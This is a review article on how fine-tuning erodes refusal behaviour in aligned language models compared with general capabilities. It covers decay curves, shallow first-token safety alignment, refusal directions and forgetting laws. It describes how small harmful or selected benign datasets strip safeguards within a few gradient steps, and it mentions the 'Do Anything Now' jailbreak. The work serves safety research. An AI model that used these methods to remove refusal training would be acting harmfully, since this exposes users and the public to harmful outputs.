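# How fast safety behavior and general capabilities decay when aligned language models keep training

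## Background: what further training can erase, and how the loss is counted

An aligned language model is one that its developer has trained first on raw text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The developer, a customer or someone who has downloaded the weights will often train the model again on new data. This can weaken both its general capabilities, such as factual knowledge or arithmetic, and its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Whether the refusals decay faster depends on what one measures and after how much training.

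### Where refusal enters

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text. Each adjustment, made from one batch of examples, is called a gradient step. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models illustrate the proportions well because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and checkpoints of every stage. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then trained on another 100 billion tokens, weighted toward code, mathematics and question answering, and on 50 or 100 billion more to get them used to long documents. These three stages took about 47 of the 56 days spent training the larger model, which has 32 billion weights.

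By then the model has most of its knowledge, including knowledge of harmful subjects, but it does not yet consistently answer questions, let alone decline them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that alignment leaves this harmful knowledge in place and changes how the model responds to requests that involve it.

Instruction fine-tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning or SFT, is the next stage. The model learns to imitate written answers to instructions. Refusals usually enter here, as training examples in which the instruction is harmful and the written answer declines it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a common form of the objective:

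total loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers to ordinary requests)

The second term is meant to keep the model useful. The developer picks α, between 0 and 1, and a high value may improve safety but weaken other skills. Ettinger and colleagues saw some of this tradeoff when they added safety examples to a trial mix. The score on an instruction-following test fell from 61.7 to 56.0, though a knowledge score rose slightly, from 50.0 to 51.7.

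After training a model to imitate examples, developers train it on judgments of quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, people compare answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and the language model's weights are adjusted to favor answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Both methods can teach refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage with over 100,000 pairs, covering writing, instruction-following and safety. In the safety pairs, the better answer is a refusal, which the developers generated by using a system prompt that told the model itself to refuse. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics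 problems.

Safety data is a small part of training. In the data for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, three safety datasets supply 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts for instruction fine-tuning (about 5%) and 26,671 of the 259,922 prompts for DPO (about 10%). Both are tiny next to the trillions of tokens in pretraining. Precise instruction-following is also trained mostly late, on a similar number of prompts (136,833 in the fine-tuning mix). If late training and little data alone made a behavior fragile, instruction-following should be about as fragile as refusal, so these two facts don't imply that refusal is lost first.

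Refusal also does not always increase from one training stage to the next. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct scored 87.7% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, after instruction fine-tuning, 94.3% after DPO and 94.9% after reinforcement learning. But when Ettinger and colleagues tested the same three checkpoints on the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, a role-play prompt that people use to get around refusals, the refusal rate fell from 90.0% to 82.9% and then to 75.2%. A developer's own later stages can therefore reduce refusal, at least of disguised requests. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), refusal of plainer requests also eroded during DPO on general preference data and during reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game, though less in models whose last stretch of pretraining had included text about safety.

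### Why developers keep training

Continued fine-tuning is further training of an aligned model on new data, for any purpose. It counts as benign when the data contain nothing harmful and nobody intends to weaken the model's safety. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe the usual arrangement as a chain, in which the original developer may do the safety training before releasing the model and a third party may then fine-tune the open weights for its own needs.

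Organizations fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, and OpenAI mentions lower latency, lower cost and better accuracy. It reports that thousands of organizations trained hundreds of thousands of models after it opened a self-serve fine-tuning service in August 2023. OpenAI is now closing that service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never used the service lost access on May 7, 2026, and active customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

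Companies still do the same thing with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes C3 AI, a software company whose proprietary type system appears in no public training data. A model that could look up the documentation had a pass rate of only 11% on the company's internal coding test. Agents and tools raised that to around 60%, but each response then took about two minutes. Thomson Reuters, another of Lorica's cases, began by lightly fine-tuning commercial models, which got better at the target tasks but worse at other things.

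The light method that Thomson Reuters used was LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, while LoRA freezes them all and learns a small correction. Where the original model multiplies by a weight matrix W, the tuned one multiplies by W + sBA. Here s is a fixed scale, and B and A are two thin matrices, the only parts that training changes. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a rank of 32 means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This reduces the computing resources needed for training. It also restricts the directions in which fine-tuning can change the model, which affects how much old skills decline.

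### Catastrophic forgetting, and the 2023 result on refusal

What happened at Thomson Reuters is called catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what a network learned in earlier training because of later training. Ung and colleagues trace the idea to 1989 work by McCloskey and Cohen. It happens because a network stores all its skills in one set of weights. When the developer trains on a new task, each gradient step moves those weights in whatever direction lowers the error on the new examples. Unless someone mixes in old examples or adds a penalty for drifting, nothing in the procedure protects performance on the old task.

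For a long time, researchers worried mostly that further training would erase a model's skills. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that it could also weaken safety behavior. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers rated 5. They then fine-tuned two aligned models for one pass over Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers with no apparent harmful content. The rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a comparable dataset, had a similar effect.

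The same paper reports larger increases from deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. That result is weak evidence about forgetting, because the attack directly trains the model to give harmful answers. The Alpaca result is more relevant here because nobody was trying to remove the model's safety behavior.

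Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations without choosing between them. The model may lose its safety training through catastrophic forgetting, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that data rewarding the model for always helping directly train it not to refuse. Forgetting should affect every neglected skill, whereas training against refusal should affect refusal specifically. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) adopted the first explanation and used the standard setup for studying forgetting, with safety as the first task and the customer's data as the second.

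### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of public tests.

- AdvBench is a collection of openly harmful instructions, which an aligned model should refuse.
- HarmBench has 320 harmful prompts in the version that Ettinger and colleagues used, some of them from AdvBench and others about copyright or with a document attached.
- MMLU asks multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics, and stands for general knowledge.
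- ARC consists of grade-school science questions with four choices each.
- GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems at grade-school level.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

The two refusal tests need a judge, either a person or, far more often, another model. Researchers report the outcome as a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines, or as an attack success rate, the share that it answers. The two rates usually add up to nearly 100%, but the total is lower when a model often neither refuses nor gives a harmful answer, for instance because it rambles. Alssum and colleagues use GSM8K as benign training data, and testing a model just trained on arithmetic reveals little about how fast arithmetic skill decays.

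### Counting the loss

The simplest measure is a subtraction. Ung and colleagues define the forgetting of task A, after training on task B, as

forgetting = (score on A before training on B) − (score on A after training on B)

The result is negative when the new training improves the score on the old task. Relative forgetting divides the same difference by the score before the new training, giving the fraction of the original score that was lost. A decay curve gives more information than either measure because it plots the score against the number of gradient steps, or some other measure of further training. Its half-life is the number of steps after which half of the original score is gone.

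Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of knowledge questions correctly. In this hypothetical case, its refusal rate falls to 19% after 50 steps of further training, and its accuracy falls to 57% after 500 steps.

| Invented example | Refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 95% | 60% |
| Score after | 19% | 57% |
| Gradient steps | 50 | 500 |
| Forgetting | 76 points | 3 points |
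| Relative forgetting | 80% | 5% |
| Half-life, if the decay is exponential | about 22 steps | about 6,760 steps |

The first five rows don't yet compare rates, because one measurement comes ten times later than the other. To put them on one scale, assume that each score decays exponentially, which means that it loses the same fraction of its current value at every step. Then a score that goes from S₀ to S in t steps has the half-life

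h = t × ln 2 / ln(S₀ / S)

For refusal, S₀/S is 95/19 = 5, so the half-life is 50 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 22 steps. For accuracy, S₀/S is 60/57, its logarithm is 0.0513, and the half-life is about 6,760 steps. On these numbers, refusal decays about 300 times as fast as accuracy. At step 50, when four fifths of the refusals have been lost, accuracy would be down by 0.3 points.

These half-lives assume exponential decay, but real curves need not be exponential. If refusal fell to 19% within ten steps and then stayed there, its true half-life would be below ten steps, yet the formula, given the score at step 50, would still return 22. The half-life for accuracy is less reliable because it extrapolates a 500-step observation more than thirteenfold. At that point the score on a four-choice test would be 30%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which is why some comparisons subtract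 chance first. A steady score can also hide a good deal of change if the model now gets different questions right, which researchers can detect only by comparing its answers with the original model's. A half-life is a fair summary when researchers have measured several points along the curve, but with only a before and an after score, it mostly reflects the assumed shape.

Wording can also exaggerate a gap. If every request that the invented model doesn't refuse counts as a successful attack, its attack success rate rose from 5% to 81%. The same change can be reported as an 80% fall in refusals or a sixteenfold rise in successful attacks. Comparing the sixteenfold rise with a 5% fall in accuracy would be unfair, because the first measures growth in failures and the other measures a loss of successes.

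### What an accuracy check can miss

Developers who fine-tune a model nearly always test whether it got better at the new task, and careful ones also test whether it got worse at old tasks. They are more likely to overlook whether it still refuses harmful requests. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that turns an aligned model into a study helper for high school students and trusts the original safety training to carry over. The helper is good at its subject, but no one tests it with dangerous requests before a student makes one.

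Guo and colleagues recently fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, or 25 gradient steps at their batch size. The attack success rate on the benchmark of Qi and colleagues rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, fell from 85.9% to 85.2%, and MMLU fell from 74.3% to 69.7%. In terms of relative forgetting, the model lost about 61% of its safe responses, 6% of its MMLU score and under 1% of its BoolQ score. These are averages over only two runs, but the gap between the safety and capability losses is far too wide for that to matter much.

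An accuracy check would have been more useful when Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same full fine-tuning. Its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss that any developer would notice. With LoRA, the model's attack success rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples, lower than before fine-tuning, but 44.8% after 5,000. By then MMLU was about three points down, at 65.3%, but BoolQ had risen from 83.7% to 86.2%, so a developer who looked only at BoolQ would have thought the model had improved. The LoRA runs used a higher learning rate and larger batches than the full fine-tuning runs, so the method is not the only difference between them.

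## How refusal falls over training steps

Guo and colleagues' scores from before and after fine-tuning show that a model can lose most of its refusals in 25 gradient steps, but not when during those steps the loss happens. To measure that, researchers have to save checkpoints (copies of the weights) during training and test each one. Few do, because each extra checkpoint means generating and judging hundreds more answers.

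Most studies that track refusal over training steps report attack success rates, so the tables below count every harmful request that didn't produce a successful attack as a safe response. "Half gone" is the half-life of those safe responses.

### Harmful training data

The fastest fall recorded here comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers and tested it on the same 330 instructions as the 2023 study of Alpaca and Dolly. The attack success rate was 1.5% at the start, 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Linear interpolation between steps two and four puts the halfway point at about step three. The full run made 25 passes over the data and ended at 88.9%, one percentage point higher than at step six.

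In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three newer models on harmful data and had a language model grade the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). After 300 steps, the average grade on AdvBench was between 4.59 and 4.74, so at most about a tenth of the answers can have been clear refusals.

| Study | Model and harmful data | Learning rate, batch size | First reported loss | Half gone |
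|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 examples | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 64 | step 2 (22.4% attack success) | about step 3 |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a public harmful dataset | 1 × 10⁻⁴, 4 | step 300 (average grade 4.74) | before step 300 |

Like the ten-example attack of 2023, both runs trained directly against refusal, so they are weak evidence about forgetting.

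### Benign training data

Qi, Panda and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless tasks, with the same learning rate and batch size. One task was turning questions into SQL database queries, and the other was summarizing chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset. Ten steps of training raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 13.6% for the SQL model and 22.1% for the summarization model. After more than 600 steps, the rates were 14.9% and 25.5%. About 90% of the SQL model's total rise and 86% of the summarization model's came in the first ten steps.

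These two pairs of numbers show why half-lives can be misleading. For the summaries, the share of safe responses fell from 98.5% to 77.9% in ten steps. If the decay were exponential, the half-life would be about 30 steps, and the model would refuse almost nothing by step 600. At that point it still gave safe responses to 74.5% of the requests. A half-life calculated from the final checkpoint alone would be roughly 1,500 steps, which is 50 times as long, and neither estimate describes the run.

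Some benign runs caused no visible loss of refusal. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT went from 1.8% to 2.0% after the same summarization task, though at a quarter of the learning rate.

#### The five-step report

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that refusal drops sharply within five gradient steps, and they cite *What is in Your Safe Data?* by He, Xia and Henderson (2024) as the source. That paper contains neither the claim nor a step-by-step curve. He and colleagues studied which benign examples do the most damage, and they tested their models after training ended.

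One of their side experiments comes close, however. They ranked benign examples by gradient similarity to known harmful examples, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the highest-ranked ones in batches of 20. They normally used 100 examples, which would make one pass five steps. The attack success rate on AdvBench, initially zero, was 48.8% after one pass and 54.8% after five. If the one-pass and five-pass runs followed the same path, nearly nine tenths of the increase came in the first five steps.

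But those examples came from the top of a ranking designed to find dangerous data. Examples from the bottom of the same ranking gave 7.3% after one pass. A hundred Alpaca examples picked at random gave an average of 13.0% after five passes, though runs varied widely (the standard deviation was 8.6 points). "Within five steps" fairly describes the worst benign data that He and colleagues could find, but not benign data in general.

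#### How much the speed varies

The same model can lose its refusals at very different speeds on similar data. He et al. trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random GSM8K problems and got an attack success rate of 41.0%. Qi, Panda et al. trained the same model for three passes over GSM8K and got 3.3%. The two studies used different test requests and different judges, and He et al. also used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, so we can't tell from these two results which difference mattered.

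Results on newer models disagree just as much. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained three models on a cleaned-up version of Alpaca for 300 steps. The models' average grades on AdvBench were 1.04 for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.13 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.00 for Qwen3-4B, so almost every answer was still a clear refusal. But Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals with 25 steps of full fine-tuning. The most likely reason for the difference is that Wang, Hu and colleagues used LoRA, which also left refusal intact in Guo and colleagues' shortest run.

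Step counts are also hard to compare when batch sizes differ. Llama-2-7B-Chat processed 640 examples in ten steps with batches of 64. Three hundred steps with batches of 4 would process 1,200 examples, less than twice as many.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the longest run in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples for ten epochs, or about 6,250 steps, with a very low learning rate to get smooth curves. They measured safety with a reward model's score, where higher is safer. The score fell from about 5.0 to 4.0 early in training and then dropped below 1.0. Because the score has no natural zero, it can't be converted into a share of refusals, and a halving of the score doesn't mean that half the safety is gone.

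| Study | Model and benign data | Learning rate, batch size | First reported loss | Half gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, SQL queries | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 64 | step 10 (13.6% attack success) | not by step 600 (14.9%) |
| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, chat summaries | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 64 | step 10 (22.1%) | not by step 600 (25.5%) |
| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, benign examples selected for risk | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 20 | step 5 (48.8%) | between steps 5 and 25 |
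| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 random Alpaca examples | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 20 | step 25 (13.0%) | not by step 25 |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, cleaned Alpaca | 1 × 10⁻⁴, 4 | none by step 300 | not by step 300 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 5,000 Dolly examples | 5 × 10⁻⁶, 8 | early phase (score 5.0 to 4.0) | no refusal rate |

"First reported loss" is the first checkpoint the researchers give a number for. The true first loss may come earlier, and in the first two rows it almost certainly does. Every model in both tables has 8 billion weights or fewer, which is small by 2026 standards.

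### Why the early loss can be fast

Qi, Panda and colleagues explain the speed by looking at where in an answer safety training has its effect. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer | request) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × …

Safety training can make a harmful answer unlikely by shrinking all of these factors or only the first few. In the extreme case, where the first factor is zero and the rest are unchanged, the model would never begin a harmful answer but would readily finish one that someone else had begun.

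Real models came close to this. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. That rate dropped to 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the rate for the base version of Gemma from 85.4% to 1.0%.

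Conversely, the aligned Llama model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when its answer already contained the first five tokens of a harmful response, and in 57.0% when it contained the first forty.

The group also compared the aligned and base models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had mostly changed the model's predictions for the start of an answer.

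Further training on harmful examples then works as follows.

1. The training loss adds up −log p over the tokens of the target answer, where p is the probability that the model gives to each one. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with a probability of 0.1% adds 6.9.
2. The aligned model expects to write "I cannot", so it gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability. Once the answer is under way, the later tokens come as less of a surprise. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured the loss and the size of the gradient at each position, and both were substantially larger for the first few tokens.
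3. Each gradient step combines the gradients from all positions, so the opening has an outsized influence on the direction in which the weights move. After a few steps, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original was largest at the opening.
4. When the opening changes from a refusal to an answer, the rest follows, because safety training had done little to the later tokens.
5. As the new opening becomes likely, its loss shrinks and so does the push on the weights. The curve flattens.

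The fifth step of the account is an inference from how the loss works, but it fits the run that went from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps and then stopped. Qi, Panda and colleagues write of larger gradient steps at the opening, but they used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales gradients so that each weight moves by a similar amount whether the gradient is large or small. A large gradient at the opening therefore mostly affects the direction the model moves, and has much less effect on the distance.

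#### Harmless data and the same mechanism

SQL queries don't teach a model to answer harmful requests, so explaining why refusal falls in the benign case takes an extra step. Qi, Panda and colleagues noticed that aligned models also assign very high probability to stock openings for helpful answers, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The responses in the SQL and summary datasets leave out these openings, which again produced large gradients on the first few tokens. The researchers hypothesize that as the model unlearns its stock openings for ordinary requests, its stock openings for harmful ones are also disrupted.

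Two other groups report consistent results. He et al. took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists without changing their content. This raised the attack success rate after training from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that such data may shift the start of a response from an apology to "1." In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen et al. (2026) sorted the Dolly dataset by the size of each example's gradient. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, which clash with an aligned model's wordy style. Training Qwen-2.5-7B on the top fifth raised its attack success rate on AdvBench from 2.1% to 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for a random fifth and 5.8% for a fifth with mid-sized gradients.

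The most direct test was to hold the opening still. Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the training objective so that it strongly discouraged the model from altering its predictions for the first five tokens and barely restricted the rest. This is how the final attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat changed:

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | First five tokens protected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
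| Chat summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| SQL queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |

The model still learned the benign tasks almost as well. When the restriction applied equally to all tokens, a weak one did not prevent the loss of safety, and a strong one severely reduced the model's performance on the new task.

The experiment is good evidence that the opening matters, since protecting it is enough to preserve the measured refusals, but it doesn't show that the damage begins there. A refusal happens in the first few tokens, so the test can detect deeper damage only if that damage changes the opening. A method that protects the opening would hide that damage.

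In a second experiment, the researchers extended safety training further into the answer by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. The new model lost less safety than the original under benign fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning could still break it, although the attack success rate was lower in several cases. So shallow safety training seems to explain part of why refusal falls so fast, and more of it for benign data than for harmful data.

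Safety training can also reach beyond the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces a staged version of DPO and compares it with the standard one. On a measure of how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers at positions 20 to 100, well past the opening, standard DPO averaged 3.3 and the staged version 9.0. If the first-tokens explanation is right, models trained with the staged version should lose their refusals more slowly, and a developer's choice of safety method would help determine the shape of the curve.

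### What changes inside the model

The first-tokens explanation concerns the model's output. Several groups have looked at the weights and the internal activity of models during further training.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked the weights. They first made two reference copies of each model, one trained further to be safe and the other trained on harmful answers. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives a "safety direction" and a "danger direction" in the space of all possible weights. During benign fine-tuning, they measured how far the model had moved along each:

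p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V̂⟩

Here θ₀ is the original weights, θₜ is the weights at step t, and V̂ is one of the two directions, scaled to length one. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which gives how far the weights have moved along V̂.

In all six combinations of three models and two datasets, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. This means benign fine-tuning did not reduce safety by reversing the safety training. When the researchers moved the original weights along the danger direction by hand, safety declined, so the direction does affect behavior.

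It is less clear whether drift along the danger direction explains the loss of refusals under benign training. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the weight changes from benign and harmful training on Llama-3.1-8B after 25 steps, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The changes from ordinary Alpaca examples had a similarity of 0.29 with those from one harmful dataset and 0.11 with those from another, even though Alpaca training left the model's refusals in place. Training on written answers probably moves the weights in partly the same direction whatever the answers contain, so drift along the danger direction may partly reflect training in general. The drift would need to go far enough, or change the right weights, before refusals weakened.

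#### The shrinking refusal signal

A model's hidden states are the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while it processes text. Earlier research found that harmful requests shift these states in particular directions, and that refusal depends on the shift. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) repeats the basic test on several aligned models. The models refused 92% to 99% of harmful requests at first, but only 2% to 6% after the researchers removed the refusal direction at every layer. Removing a random direction made no difference.

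In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) followed this signal through further training. They identified a small set of refusal directions in each model before training. At successive checkpoints, they then measured the size of the hidden state's component along those directions and how closely the hidden state as a whole aligned with them. Their main analysis used just ten harmful training examples.

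For Llama-3.1-8B, the size of the signal fell from 1.00 to 0.68 and the closeness from 0.91 to 0.63, while the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. In relative terms, the signal lost about a third of its size and the model lost 37% of its safe responses. The refusal directions also shifted, so the mechanism itself had changed, rather than the model just using it less often.

Asif and Amiri conclude that generic catastrophic forgetting does not adequately explain the loss of refusal. They reason that the training updates acted on the refusal directions when they could have avoided them. Their conclusion bears on the two explanations that the 2023 study left open, general forgetting and a specific conflict between helpfulness and refusal.

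The evidence only partly supports a conflict specific to refusal. The analysis covers only refusal, so it can't show whether the refusal directions moved more than those that carry other abilities, such as arithmetic. Harmful examples also train against refusal by design, so it is unsurprising that the refusal directions moved.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports that after fine-tuning on small harmful datasets, the change to the weights lay 2.1 to 2.5 times as much along the refusal direction as along a random one. This difference is real but modest, because a hidden state has thousands of directions and the refusal direction still accounts for a tiny part of the change. Steering a fine-tuned Llama model along the refusal direction brought its refusal rate on harmful requests to 37% at best, compared with 92% before fine-tuning. This suggests that a weaker refusal signal was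 not the whole problem, since strengthening it should then have restored more refusals.

### Three candidate shapes

#### Steep, then flat

The evidence for a steep fall followed by a plateau comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues, who saw it in the harmful run and both benign ones. The harmful run levelled off with almost no refusals left, but in the benign runs the model kept about three quarters or more of its safe responses through hundreds of further steps. The first-tokens explanation can account for this, since the model needs to unlearn its stock openings only once, and after that, training on SQL queries does little more to change how its responses begin.

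#### Flat, then steep

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, its weights moved 6.0 along the danger direction while its safety score dropped only one point. The drift then slowed, and the score collapsed. Five of their six combinations of model and dataset showed these two phases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, which declined more evenly.

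They connect this to a "safety basin", a region around the aligned model's weights in which behavior stays safe. Bach and colleagues describe its edge as sharp, with safety collapsing almost at once when the weights cross it. A model could then drift for a long time without visible effect. But the idea of the basin comes from experiments that nudge the weights in random directions, and fine-tuning doesn't move them at random. Springer and colleagues derive a similar shape from theory, in which loss grows as the fourth power of training time.

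Refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat fell steeply and then leveled off in one group's experiments, but held steady and then fell in the other's, so the shape of the curve can't be a fixed property of the model. The two groups trained it in very different ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a low learning rate and LoRA, which usually starts with one of its two thin matrices set to zero, so its correction to the model's weights also starts at zero. Together, these choices would make refusal change more slowly at first.

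Both groups may have seen parts of one S-shaped curve. The six-step harmful run is weak evidence for this, as its attack success rate rose by about 10 points per step over the first two steps, 27 over the next two and 6 over the last two. Even this run, the fastest fall on record, had a brief slow start. A group that tested at step ten and again at step 600 would miss a start like that, while a group that stretched it over hundreds of steps would see mostly the slow part. But an S-shaped curve doesn't explain why some benign runs level off with most refusals intact, and no one has yet tested a single model often enough during training, at several learning rates, to settle the question.

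#### A fall with partial recovery

Wang, Hu and colleagues found a third shape in Llama-3.2-3B, where refusal of harmful requests fell and then at least partly recovered. They altered harmless requests so that the model would at first refuse them, and trained it to give the ordinary harmless answers. This teaches the model to replace refusals with answers, but only where answering is fine. In a version where the alterations followed a pattern that was easy to pick up, compliance with harmful requests rose early in training and then largely went away. In a version without an obvious pattern, the model also recovered somewhat, but it was still less safe at step 300 than in the other versions.

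The paper's explanation is that the model can learn to ignore the alterations wherever they follow a pattern, so it can fit the training data without refusing less in general. This would explain why the recovery was larger in the patterned version.

These datasets were artificial, and the same model showed no fall on ordinary Alpaca data. But a recovery could have gone unseen in the two benign runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which have only two reported points after the start, at step ten and after step 600. The attack success rate on summaries could have risen directly from 22.1% to 25.5%, or it could have peaked much higher in between and come back down.

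## How knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following fall over training steps

Step-by-step measurements of capabilities, unlike those of refusal, are missing for the start of training, because the most detailed early study, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024), begins at step 50. The paper fits a formula to the steps after that. Later work supports the general shape of the curve but not the paper's most pessimistic conclusion.

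### The 2024 power law

Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on two datasets, using LoRA at six ranks between 8 and 256, for 260 gradient steps of 32 examples each. The first dataset, OpenOrca, contains answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a wide range of instructions. The second contains the raw text of 100 news articles from September 2023, too recent for the model to have seen. The analysis excludes the first 50 steps, which were a warmup period.

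Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by comparing the fine-tuned model's predictions with the original model's, rather than by using a test score. The original model predicted the next token throughout a set of encyclopedia articles, and Kalajdzievski checked how much probability, p, the fine-tuned model gave to the same tokens. The paper calls the average of −log p, a cross-entropy, "forgetting". "Prediction drift" would be a better name, because the average rises whenever the two models' predictions move apart, even if the fine-tuned model's are better. The average is above zero even before fine-tuning, because the original model isn't certain of its own predictions.

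The drift rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new data fell:

drift = s − c × (fine-tuning loss)

The line explained 94.5% of the variance on OpenOrca and 97.4% on the news articles. Its slope, c, was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for news, so each 0.1 drop in fine-tuning loss came with a rise in drift of about 0.17 on OpenOrca and 0.11 on news.

A second formula gives the drift in terms of the size and length of the training run:

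drift(P, N) = C − k × [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

P is the number of weights that training can change, and N is the number of gradient steps. As either grows, the bracket shrinks and the drift rises toward a ceiling, C, which makes the formula a "shifted" power law. The constants a and b set the scales for P and N, the exponents α and β control how much each matters, and k and ρ stretch the whole curve. For OpenOrca, the published constants work out to C = 0.99, k = 0.0035, a = 388,000, b = 23.6, α = 0.035, β = 0.147 and ρ = 7.69. The exponents for the news articles are similar.

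With the OpenOrca constants, the formula gives these values:

| Drift after | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 260 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 (20 million trained weights) | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Rank 256 (640 million trained weights) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The curve rises more slowly as training continues. At rank 8, it rises by 0.09 between steps 50 and 100, but by only 0.06 between steps 100 and 200. Training 32 times as many weights makes surprisingly little difference. At a drift of 0.87, the fine-tuned model gives the original model's predicted token a geometric mean probability of about 42%.

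At rank 8, the formula gives a negative drift before about step 6, which is impossible for a cross-entropy. So we can't use it for the first ten steps, when the same model lost most of the refusals it would ever lose on the SQL and summary data. Drift also doesn't translate directly into lost skill. On ARC, which Kalajdzievski ran every 50 steps, accuracy fell much less with training on OpenOrca than on the news articles.

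### Later tests of the law

The first test is in Kalajdzievski's own appendix, which applies the OpenOrca fits to the same model trained in other ways, including full fine-tuning, LoRA at ranks up to 2,500, and training only the top three layers. The straight line relating drift to fine-tuning loss now explained only 18.5% of the variance, while the power law explained 87.1%. So fine-tuning loss predicted drift well only when the training method stayed the same.

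Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, tried a similar idea on a much larger scale, with 1,500 runs of full fine-tuning. Their models had between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights and no alignment training. They measured forgetting as the increase in the model's loss on its original pretraining data:

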